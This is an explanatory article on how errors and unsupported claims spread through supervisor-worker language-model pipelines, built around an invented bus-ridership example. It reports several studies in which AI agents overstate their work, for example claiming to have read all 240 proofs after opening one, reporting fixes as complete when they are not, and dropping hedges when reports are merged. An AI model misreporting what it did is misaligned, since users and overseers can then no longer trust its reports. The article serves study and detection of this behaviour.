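# Error propagation in supervisor-worker LLM pipelines: unsupported worker reports and source checks at handoffs

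## What is a supervisor-worker pipeline, and what does the supervisor see?

In a supervisor-worker pipeline, one language model (the supervisor) divides a task into parts, several other models (the workers) do the parts, and an integrator merges their reports into a single result. The integrator is often the supervisor itself, though some systems use a separate model. Developers use these pipelines mostly for work that involves more reading than one model can comfortably handle, such as literature searches, market research, and audits of large codebases. Many systems call the supervisor an orchestrator or lead agent, and the workers subagents.

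A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" to mean a language model combined with software that turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Most of these actions are calls to tools, such as a web search, a page download or a database query. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at a given step, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. Text outside the window can affect the next output only through what the model learned in training.

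### One question through the pipeline

In an invented example, a user asks whether free bus travel increased bus ridership in three towns, Arden, Brill and Corley. The supervisor writes a plan, splits the question by town and sends a short written assignment to each of three workers. The Arden worker runs some searches, opens a dozen pages, discards most of them and follows a link to a council document. It returns a report of a few paragraphs that includes the sentence "ridership rose 12 percent in the first year" and a link to that document. The other two workers return similar reports. The supervisor reads all three, perhaps starts a fourth worker to fill a gap, and writes an answer with the links attached.

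Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a production supervisor-worker system, the Research feature of the Claude assistant. A lead agent analyses the query and saves its plan to external memory, so that the plan is kept when the system truncates a context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic arrived at that list after shorter instructions failed. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The prompts also scale effort to the complexity of the query. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four subagents with 10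 to 15 calls each, and a complex question may get more than ten subagents.

The subagents search, assess the results, search again and return their findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether more research is needed. Once it has enough, another model, the CitationAgent, goes through the source documents and the research report and marks where citations belong. The pipeline therefore returns to the source documents after the workers have finished. Anthropic writes that this step ensures proper attribution of all claims, but does not describe what happens when the CitationAgent finds no supporting passage for a sentence.

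It is hard to tell from outside how much of this design is still in use. Anthropic's *Using Research on Claude*, the help page for the feature, describes its searches and citations but not its architecture. Anthropic's *Release notes* list no change to Research between late October 2025 and mid-November 2026. The models have very probably changed, since the 2025 tests used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Anthropic removed Opus 4 from Claude's model menu in January 2026.

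The visible changes are in Anthropic's tools for developers, which are separate from Research. In the 2025 system, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish. In Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for people building their own agents on Claude, subagents run in the background by default and their reports arrive in a later turn. The deep-research command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, departs further from the 2025 system. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a script holds the intermediate results instead of a lead model's context, and agents cross-check the sources and vote on each claim. The final report omits claims that fail and marks as unverified those that the verifiers could not check, for instance because of a technical error. The plain design, in which a lead model works from what its subagents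 send back, is still available.

### Why workers return summaries

If ten workers each read twenty pages of 5,000 tokens, they read a million tokens in total, five times the context window limit in Anthropic's 2025 system. If each worker then writes a 1,000-token report, the supervisor receives 10,000 tokens. Anthropic therefore treats compression as the essence of search. Each subagent explores one aspect of the question in its own context window and condenses the most important material for the lead agent.

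Context windows have grown since then, though unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came with a window of one million tokens in beta. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026) list 1,047,576 tokens for GPT-4.1-mini, 400,000 for GPT-5 and 32,768 for the Qwen3 models they tried. Their system, built at the search company Zeta Alpha, can inspect hundreds of documents for one question, which would strain even the largest of these windows. Keeping a window lean can help even when the text would fit because, as Reid and colleagues describe, agents may lose track of earlier instructions or the overall objective as the window fills up. Anthropic recommends using a subagent for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results and file contents.

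Separate context windows also let the workers run at the same time. Anthropic reports that it cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex queries by running subagents in parallel and letting each one make several tool calls at once.

A worker's summary saves the supervisor from processing pages the worker has already processed, but the pipeline as a whole still uses many tokens. By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. Anthropic found that Opus 4 leading a group of Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent on an internal research test. This is a vendor's figure on its own test, and it doesn't isolate the benefit of dividing the work, because Anthropic attributes most of the success of such systems to the number of tokens they use.

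*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) calls the drawback of this arrangement a "coordination tax." A single agent keeps one running history that every later step can access. Multiple agents have to compress their shared context into messages, which loses information.

### What reaches the integrator

According to the developer documentation for Anthropic's software kit, a subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent agent. In the bus example, the integrator therefore has the user's question, its own plan, three reports and some links. It does not have the text of the council document, the search queries, the pages that failed to load, the pages the worker opened and rejected, or any reasoning by the worker about whether 12 percent was a count or an estimate. It sees these only if the worker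 includes them in its report.

As a result, a figure that rests on one search snippet can look the same to the supervisor as a figure that six documents confirm. The problem is worse for negative findings. "No evidence of a fall in ridership in Brill" may follow ten careful searches or a single search that timed out. The kit does flag some failures. If a subagent reaches its turn limit, the kit marks its output as partial, and if an API error cuts a subagent short, the kit never presents the error as the result. These flags show whether the worker finished its run, but not whether it found good evidence. Claude Code also scans each final message for text that imitates system instructions, but this is a security measure and does not check whether the claims are true.

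The worker also lacks some of the supervisor's information. It normally starts with its standing instructions, its tools and the prompt the supervisor wrote, but not the supervisor's conversation or tool results. The Arden worker may therefore have no information showing that the user is deciding whether to copy the policy and so cares a great deal whether a rise was measured or only expected.

More information can be lost after the handoff. The parent may summarize a subagent's report again in its own response, unless instructed to reproduce the text verbatim. Since November 2025, Anthropic has summarized earlier messages in ordinary Claude conversations that approach their length limit, so early text can be shortened before the conversation ends.

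Links reduce the problem but don't remove it. An integrator with a page-fetching tool can open the council document, but this uses up the context that the summary was meant to save. In the Zeta Alpha system, reader agents tag every extracted snippet with an identifier computed from the page's address. An aggregator agent merges the snippets into a mini-report for each task and preserves the identifiers, which a writer agent then turns into a bibliography. Câmara and colleagues present this as a guarantee that a reader can trace each claim to its origin. But the writer agent works from the mini-reports, two rewrites away from the pages, and an identifier doesn't show whether its page supports the sentence that cites it.

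Anthropic compares the loss to the game of telephone and suggests, as a partial fix, that subagents save their output to files and pass back only a reference. The output then isn't paraphrased as it passes through the lead agent. Anthropic recommends this especially for code, reports and data visualizations. If the saved file is the worker's own report, however, it still lacks the text of the sources.

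### Stars, chains and joined outputs

A supervisor and its workers form a star, in which each worker exchanges messages with the supervisor but not with other workers. Kim and colleagues call this centralized coordination. With *n* workers and *r* rounds of assignment, the supervisor handles on the order of *r* × *n* exchanges. They compare it with a single agent and three other arrangements. In a decentralized system, every agent exchanges messages with every other over several rounds of debate. A hybrid system adds some links between workers to the star. In an independent system, the workers never communicate, and an aggregator concatenates their outputs without comparing them. If one output gives Arden's rise as 12 percent and another gives it as 4, both figures appear in the result and the reader has to resolve the conflict.

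A linear chain is another design, not among the five that Kim and colleagues tested. For example, one model extracts figures, a second drafts a text from them, and a third edits the draft. Reid and colleagues call a fixed sequence like this a workflow rather than an agent system because its path is set in advance. In a chain of *k* models, the first output passes through *k* − 1 handoffs, and each model sees only what the previous one passed on unless the design also forwards earlier material.

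In a plain star, a worker report crosses one handoff and arrives next to the others, so the integrator may notice if two reports disagree. This can happen only when two workers have investigated the same question. The supervisor in the bus example divided the work efficiently by giving each town to one worker, so it has no second report to check the Arden figure against.

Working systems combine these shapes. Zeta Alpha's system plans in a star but passes evidence along a chain from reader to aggregator to writer. Anthropic's Research adds a citation step to the end of a star. An error rate measured on a chain may be a poor guide to the error rate of a star, even though both are called "multi-agent systems".

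### Truth, support and faithfulness

A reader judging the final answer can ask whether the sentence on Arden is true, whether the cited document supports it, and whether it matches what the worker reported. The third question is about faithfulness, here meaning agreement between a text and the material its writer worked from.

Suppose the council document dates from before the change and contains the council's forecast that ridership would rise by 12 percent. The worker reported that ridership rose 12 percent, and the integrator copied the sentence unchanged. Suppose passenger counters later recorded a 12 percent rise. The sentence is then true and matches the worker report, but the cited document does not support it, because a forecast cannot establish what happened afterwards.

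Whether the sentence is true, whether the source supports it and whether it is faithful to the worker report are separate questions. If the counters had recorded 4 percent, the sentence would be false, still unsupported and still faithful to the worker report. If the integrator had written that the council expected a 12 percent rise, the source would have supported the final text, but the text would no longer have matched the worker report. If the document were a later count from faulty equipment, it could fully support the sentence and the sentence could still be wrong.

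Evaluations often fail to separate these questions. Anthropic used a language model to judge the outputs of its research system. The rubric defined factual accuracy as whether the claims match the sources, which is a measure of support rather than truth. Citation accuracy, defined as whether the cited sources match the claims, also measured support. The evaluation tested truth directly when a question had a clear answer, such as which pharmaceutical companies have the three largest research budgets. None of the rubric's items compared the final report with what the workers had returned, so a low score could not show whether an error came from a worker or from merging the workers' results.

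Câmara and colleagues gave 20 percent of their score to the share of claims backed by a citation and 10 percent to the share of citations accompanied by a verbatim excerpt. A genuine excerpt can still fail to fully support the claim it accompanies. Kim and colleagues used task success as their main outcome, which is closer to measuring whether an answer is true, but a system can succeed on that measure by giving the right figure even if it cites the wrong page.

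## How do worker reports come to claim more than the evidence shows?

The Arden worker in the bus example copied a real figure from a real document but reported it as a measured result when it was a forecast. Many of the errors that researchers have found in agents' reports are similar, in that the agent did some of the work but reported more than that work supported. The table lists six such errors, each with an example from the bus question.

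| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| An inference reported as a finding | The council expected a 12 percent rise, and the worker reports that ridership rose 12 percent. |
| A lost qualification | A study puts the rise at "roughly 12 percent, excluding school buses," and the worker reports 12 percent. |
| A real source attached to the wrong claim | The worker links Brill's passenger count to a sentence about Arden. |
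| Partial work reported as complete | The worker opens three of Corley's ten annual reports and writes that it reviewed all ten. |
| A true observation stretched to a wider conclusion | Ridership rose on one route in May, and the worker reports a rise across the whole town. |
| A failed search reported as absence | The council's website times out, and the worker reports that Brill published no figures. |

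One sentence can contain several of these errors. The Arden sentence drops a qualification and so presents an inference as a finding. The table leaves out simple mistakes, such as miscounting, and bad research that the worker reports accurately. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for diagnosing the failures of search agents, has a category for agents that never inspected a key source. A worker that skipped such a source has still given an accurate report if it states that it didn't look there.

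### Lost qualifications and failed searches

Sometimes the text a worker reads leaves out qualifications that appear elsewhere in the source. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model judged how strongly papers expressed their main result. In some fields, it usually judged the wording in the abstract to be stronger than the wording in the discussion section. A worker that can't get past a paywall may therefore summarize an abstract correctly and still report too much certainty. The test covered one model, a few journals and one publisher, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

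The wording of a source can have a similar effect. "Free travel increases ridership" is a generic, a general statement that doesn't specify how many towns or passengers it covers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret such statements. It concluded that models may write overly broad summaries because they read generics more broadly than the authors intended. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with the original papers and with expert digests, and found that the models tended to exaggerate and overgeneralize.

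A failed search can easily go unreported because the agent may get no sign that anything went wrong. A database can return an error message, but a search engine returns its best matches whether or not the answer is among them. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search engine cannot detect its own failure, and cites earlier work in which agents treated an empty response as data.

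*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and checking business agents, separates four outcomes of a lookup: it finds a value, succeeds but finds nothing, fails, or finds something out of date. Only a lookup that succeeds but finds nothing can support a claim that a record doesn't exist, and only if the source would have contained that record. If Brill's council publishes its ridership in scanned reports that the search tool doesn't index, an empty result is no evidence that the figures don't exist.

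In one question, *GroundEval* (2026) asks agents whether anyone wrote a postmortem for a particular incident. The agent must correctly answer "no" and must also have checked the places where a postmortem would be.

### Files that no agent opened

Partial work reported as complete is easier to measure, because a computer can log which files an agent opens. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave five review tasks to coding agents, which can read files and run commands as well as write code. Three tasks concerned code, including a security audit and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The two document tasks were to turn a software team's 519 backlog documents into a planning brief and to vet 240 mathematical proofs. The agents were prompted to report how they had scoped their reviews. Each set of files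 fitted within the context window of every proprietary model, so those models didn't skip files for lack of room.

A script measured the work done. It counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had reached the context of the agent or one of its subagents. This is a lenient test, since one line out of hundreds is enough. For runs that missed at least one file, a language model then compared the agent's final response with the list of untouched files and gave the response one of three labels:

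- An explicit overclaim, if the agent claimed to have read everything.
- An omission, if the agent left the gap unmentioned.
- An admission, if the agent disclosed the gap.

Smyth and colleagues use "misleading" to cover both overclaims and omissions. Applying these labels doesn't require judging what the agent intended or how good the review was.

The study tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, were open-weight. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent), the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8 percent ended in an explicit overclaim, 27.5 percent in an omission and 19.6 percent in an admission. The share that ended in a misleading report, meaning an overclaim or an omission, ranged from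 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, so checking the sentence would not have revealed that the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. Compiling a file doesn't put its contents into the model's context.

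Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that overclaimed missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for runs that touched every file. Runs that reported a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but readers of those reports could tell that the review was partial.

One experiment in the study closely resembles a supervisor-worker pipeline. The Claude and GPT-5.6 models did the same tasks in 600 runs that required them to delegate to subagents and 600 that forbade it. With delegation, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and the share of planted defects that the agents reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. This increase came mainly from the Claude models, since the GPT models were above 90 percent with or without delegation.

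The counts imply that misleading reports nonetheless fell from 46 to 30.5 percent of all runs, because many more reviews were complete. Delegation also changed which reviews were incomplete, so the 80.7 and 93.8 percent figures describe different sets of runs. Smyth and colleagues scored only the lead agent's final response, so the scores don't show whether a subagent misreported its coverage or the lead agent dropped a disclosure when it merged the reports.

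All of these rates come from tasks that the team made demanding on purpose, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. I wouldn't read 67.9 or 80.4 percent as a rate for agents' work in general. The team also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### 225 passing tests

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) is the better source for ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues drew two samples from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. They used one sample to learn what the errors look like and the other to learn how common they are.

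For the first sample, they collected claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven subtypes under four headings, and some claims fell under more than one heading. Overstated task success accounted for 69.3 percent of the claims, misreported observations for 13.3 percent, faulty technical explanations for 12.4 percent, and evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version for 8.3 percent. These shares cover only errors that a user noticed. A misattributed source is probably harder to notice than a program that still doesn't work, so the true share of misattributed evidence may be higher than 8.3 percent.

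The second sample contained one report from each of a set of randomly selected sessions, and 435 of these reports were within the study's scope. One author compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as faithful if the records supported its full scope, and as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it identifiably went beyond them. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful, and claims that the records couldn't settle counted as unresolved. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

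In one case, an agent was working on a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. It merged the changes, 225 tests passed, and it pushed the result and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a different branch in the main repository. The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The tests were good evidence about the code, but they didn't show whether the agent had pushed it to the right branch.

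Other cases match the rest of the table. One agent reported that a new fix was live and healthy, citing a health check that belonged to the previous version. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next try. In a third case, a delegated assessment suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound. After the handoff, the final report dropped the "might" and stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio, although nothing in the session had isolated the component as the cause.

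Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares them with the record of the work behind it. On 2,356 claims, it flagged 87.0 percent of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of the faithful ones. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model flagged 59.7 percent of the unfaithful ones and 4.2 percent of the faithful ones. These figures may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the labels may share its errors, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

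However, the detector needs the full work record. In the Anthropic kit described earlier, a parent agent receives only the subagent's final message, so it couldn't run this check unless the developer saved the subagent's tool calls and gave the parent access to them.

### A repair that lasted less than a second

Even a full work record can mislead. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested agents on repairing faults in running software. For a side experiment, they altered one task so that no repair could hold, because a process beyond the agent's reach restored the database fault about once per second. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs and as unresolved in the other 6. On the unaltered task, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

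The agents' tool output shows how the 11 false reports came about. In each case, the agent made a test write to the database, and the write succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. The agent ran a relevant check and read the result correctly. But the result supported only the claim that a write had just succeeded, not the claim that the fault was resolved, because one successful write can't show that a repair will last.

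The agent was overconfident, but it did not invent its result. It would have done so if it had reported a test that it never ran, or reported success after seeing the fault come back. A reviewer can find a test that never ran by checking the log, which also showed that Claude Sonnet 5 never opened the 239 proofs. Here the log would show a successful test just before the claim, so a reviewer might reasonably accept it. Repeating the test over several seconds would have revealed the problem.

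The figure of 11 in 17 comes from one agent configuration and a task on which a normal check was bound to mislead, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents are overconfident. Fu and colleagues present it as evidence about their grading system, which rejected all 11 false reports, and not about the agents. Their main results contain a broader sign of premature reporting. On tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the known repair in 595 runs and declared the job complete in 549 of them.

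In other cases, the agent's context already contains evidence against its claim. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9 percent. On 23 tasks, a fresh model given only the final images the agents had received recognized 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's.

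Smyth and colleagues describe a similar failure with text. They gave a model a single proof that contained a faulty step. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the step correctly without flagging the change. They suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written text. If this is right, a research worker could open the correct source and still report what sources of that kind usually contain.

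### Rewards for looking finished

Smyth and colleagues suggest that overclaiming may come from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding good responses. If the grader sees only the final report, confidently claiming that a job is finished may earn a higher reward than accurately reporting that it is partly done. This hardly matters on easy tasks, because models do the work and then report that they did it. On long or tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

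Training could lead models to overclaim in two ways. In the first, graders can't tell real completion from apparent completion, so training rewards overclaiming directly. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that models always do what they report. Training therefore never penalizes false claims of completion, and the problem appears only when the model gets harder tasks.

The study tested neither version, since it measured finished models and did not vary how they were trained. The most direct support it cites comes from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs. What a model learns from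 impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are merely tedious, or the main cause may lie elsewhere.

### From coding to research

None of the coding studies followed a research worker's report to a supervisor. Yang and colleagues studied reports to developers, who could try the software and complain, and they list reports from subagents to an orchestrator as a subject for future work.

Some of the findings probably carry over to research workers, since two of the five tasks in the overclaiming study were document reviews and developers build research workers on the same families of models. Research workers probably also claim at times to have read pages they haven't opened, but the findings don't show how often. A file review has a fixed list, so a script can identify what is missing. Web research has no such list, and a worker that stops after twelve pages hasn't necessarily left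 anything undone. A research worker is more likely to overstate how widely it searched, as in "no study has found a fall in ridership." The coding studies didn't measure claims of that kind.

Research also gives workers less feedback than programming does. A programmer's tools often produce an error when something is wrong, but a worker that misreads a council document gets no error message. I'm guessing that this makes overstatement more common in research.

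Two studies used tasks closer to research work. In the first, *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models industrial data analyses in which an early result could rule out a later step. For example, if a measuring instrument is too imprecise, an analysis of its readings isn't valid. The agents often got the early result right but ran the invalid analysis anyway. An agent can run such an analysis without reporting the result, so experts separately reviewed reports from 11 of the agents. They estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports at 47 percent of the points where they should have stopped or changed course, with an interval from 31 to 61 percent. Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop helped some of them, but 12 of the 13 still made the right choice at fewer than half of those points.

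*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared generated conclusions with published systematic reviews. Depending on the system, 94 to 100 percent of the conclusions contained at least one fact that the review did not support. These percentages overstate the problem because a single unsupported fact counts against a whole conclusion. For OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the reviews supported 60.9 percent of the individual facts. A fact taken correctly from another study could also count as unsupported, because the paper checked facts against the reviews rather than the pages the agent had read.

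A research worker can mislead even when every citation is accurate, because, as *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) notes, the cited evidence can still be an unrepresentative sample. If a worker searches only for "free bus travel success," each page it cites may support its sentence, even though the overall conclusion reflects the search terms more than the results in towns that tried free buses.

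Agents also make the opposite error of finding good evidence and failing to cite it. *APTInvestBench* (2026) compared agents' reports on cyberattacks when they had full system records and when they had reduced ones. With reduced records, the agents' citations no longer supported some of the attack steps. For 27.3 percent of those steps, the agent had retrieved complete evidence but didn't cite it. A supervisor that discarded every badly cited claim would therefore lose some that the worker had enough evidence to support.

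## What happens to an unsupported claim when reports are merged?

When merging worker reports, an integrator usually shortens them, rewrites them in one style, compares their figures and draws a conclusion. An unsupported claim can survive all of these steps, and each rewrite can make it harder to check.

### From "appears" to "should"

Suppose the Arden worker had still mistaken the council's forecast for a result, but had hedged the figure and given a page number. The table shows what happens to its sentence in an invented merge, where the other workers reported rises of 4 percent in Brill and 11 percent in Corley.

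| Step | Text | What is lost | What a later reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker report | "Ridership appears to have risen by roughly 12 percent in the first year, excluding school buses (council transport plan, page 14)." | The fact that page 14 contains a forecast | The passage itself |
| Flat statement | "Ridership in Arden rose 12 percent," with a link to the plan | "Appears," "roughly," the time period, the exclusion of school buses and the page number | The worker's original sentence and the page number |
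| Input to a calculation | "Ridership rose by an average of 9 percent across the three towns." | The 12 percent figure and its link | The three figures, the source of each and the formula |
| Premise of the conclusion | "Free travel raises ridership by almost a tenth, so your town should order more buses." | The number of towns, and the difference between a rise after the change and a rise because of it | A list of the claims that the recommendation depends on |

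The average is calculated correctly, so recalculating it would not reveal the problem. A user who opened every link would not find 9 percent on any page, and nothing in the recommendation shows that it depends on Arden. If Arden's passenger counters had recorded a 4 percent rise, the average would have been about 6 percent. Dropping the phrase about school buses causes a separate problem. If Brill and Corley count school buses, the three figures measure different things, and averaging them makes little sense even if all three are accurate.

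*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how uncertainty can be lost at a handoff. The next step usually needs a single answer, search query or field value, so a model with several plausible answers has to pick one. The next model receives that choice without the uncertainty behind it and treats it as a stable premise.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would let a reader trace a claim back to its sources. The record holds an address, an excerpt and a timestamp for each source. Links labeled by type, such as "supports" or "contradicts," connect sources, reasoning steps and claims. In the bus example, a reader could go from the recommendation to the average, from the average to the 12 percent, and from there to an excerpt containing the word "forecast." Ordinary logs are less useful for this because they record which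 searches ran and which pages were opened, but not which passage supports which sentence.

### Five outcomes

An integrator that receives the worker's sentence about Arden can do any of the following:

- Drop it. The error disappears, but so does any useful information in the sentence.
- Correct it, for example to "the council expected a 12 percent rise." For this, the integrator needs something that the worker report doesn't contain, such as the page itself or a conflicting report.
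- Preserve it, with its hedges and page number.
- Strengthen it, as the flat statement does by removing "appears."
- Build on it, by using it in a calculation, a comparison or an argument.

These can happen together. In the invented example, the integrator first strengthened the claim and then built on it twice. A claim that other claims depend on is particularly hard to remove. For example, deleting the sentence about Arden from the final answer would leave the average and the recommendation in place.

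### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often finished research reports draw conclusions stronger than their sources support, which they call "smoothing." For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for supporting passages, and another searched them for passages that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then compared the conclusion with both sets of passages and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

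One report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than building on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model whose images people had preferred to those from a version of Stable Diffusion. But a table in the same paper showed Emu3 scoring lower on an automatic benchmark. The citation was real and supported part of the conclusion, so the conclusion could have passed a simple check for a supporting passage.

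The study covered seven systems and four question sets. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more ranged from about 23 percent, for GPT-5.6 Luna on one set, to about 93 percent, for Gemini Deep Research on another. For Claude Opus 5.5, it was between 45 and 54 percent on every set.

Merging is probably not the only cause of smoothing. The scores compare finished reports with the cited pages, so they don't show whether a conclusion became too strong when a model first read a page or when it combined several. Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing. The number of sources doesn't explain much, because although systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, the relationship almost disappeared within any one system.

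### Errors traced through three research systems

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tried to find the step where each error entered a report. They studied Nvidia AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard for research agents. In all three, search tools condense web pages, workers write up the results, and a supervisor assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report before the supervisor edits it.

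The basic test takes one sentence and all the material available to the model that wrote it. A judge, GPT-5 mini, extracts the passages that support the sentence. If these don't fully support it, the test labels the sentence a hallucination, which here means only that it is unfaithful to the writer's inputs. If they do, the test checks for three citation errors: the writer relied on material that had no citation, left out the citation, or kept only some of the citations the sentence needed.

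Hirsch and colleagues used the test in two ways. First, they sampled sentences from every component on 20 questions to estimate how often each one makes mistakes. Second, they took sentences in the final reports that the cited pages didn't support, according to the copies of those pages in the systems' logs, and traced each one back through the pipeline. They tested the supervisor first. If it had represented its inputs correctly, they tested the component that had supplied the passage, and continued back until they found an error or reached the source.

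| System | Component | Model or service | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Supervisor | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Worker | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Search summary | Tavily | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Supervisor | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Worker | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
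| TrajectoryKit | Supervisor | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Worker | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |

Most of the traced errors arose during merging. In MS-Agent all of them did, since the reporter and the supervisor both merge material. Yet AI-Q's supervisor made mistakes less than half as often as its workers. The results differ partly because much of what workers write never reaches the final report, and partly because the search starts at the supervisor and stops at the first error it finds. If a worker invented a figure and the supervisor then left out the link, the method would assign the error to the supervisor alone. The 84.7 percent therefore probably understates how much the workers contributed.

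Many of these errors are also less serious than a false claim. In one report, AI-Q's supervisor paraphrased a worker's note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the link to the letter. The sentence may be accurate, but the reader can't easily check it. Hallucinations made up about 30 percent of the 200 errors traced to this supervisor and 37 percent of the 35 traced to its workers, so the supervisor introduced about 60 of the roughly 73 hallucinations in AI-Q's final reports. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations, and the supervisor repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that TrajectoryKit's smaller model is responsible, but they did not test the system with other models.

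A claim can be a hallucination by this definition and still be supported by the source it cites. One AI-Q sentence about a Japanese consumer study included points that were missing from the workers' notes, but some of those points appear on the cited page. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had information about the subject.

A supervisor can also faithfully pass on an unsupported claim. In one AI-Q run, a search summary stated that a new US Space Force office would feed its tracking data into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned such a commitment. The worker repeated the claim with links to real news articles, and the supervisor condensed the worker's note and kept the links.

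In another run, a worker invented commands for resizing a cluster of machines on a schedule and cited real Google documentation. The supervisor shortened this to a general recommendation to schedule changes to the cluster's limits. A reader could have disproved the invented commands by running them, but the general recommendation is much harder to test.

Four graduate students helped validate the method on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two labeled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final label for 76 percent of the sentences. The students compared each sentence with the workers' notes, the plan and a list of source titles. Under their instructions, they didn't need to open external pages, so their labels can't establish whether a cited page supports a sentence, whether the workers' notes were accurate or whether the claim is true. An annotator following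 these instructions could have marked the Space Force sentence as correct. The automatic method does compare final sentences with saved pages, but the students' labels don't test that comparison. The labels also cover only one of the three systems.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. The first gave the supervisor excerpts taken directly from single pages instead of the workers' notes, because such excerpts had an error rate of only 3.8 percent. On 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. The second change, telling the supervisor not to use uncited information, raised the share to 69.6 percent. These figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for much of the gain.

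### A chain that lowered its error score

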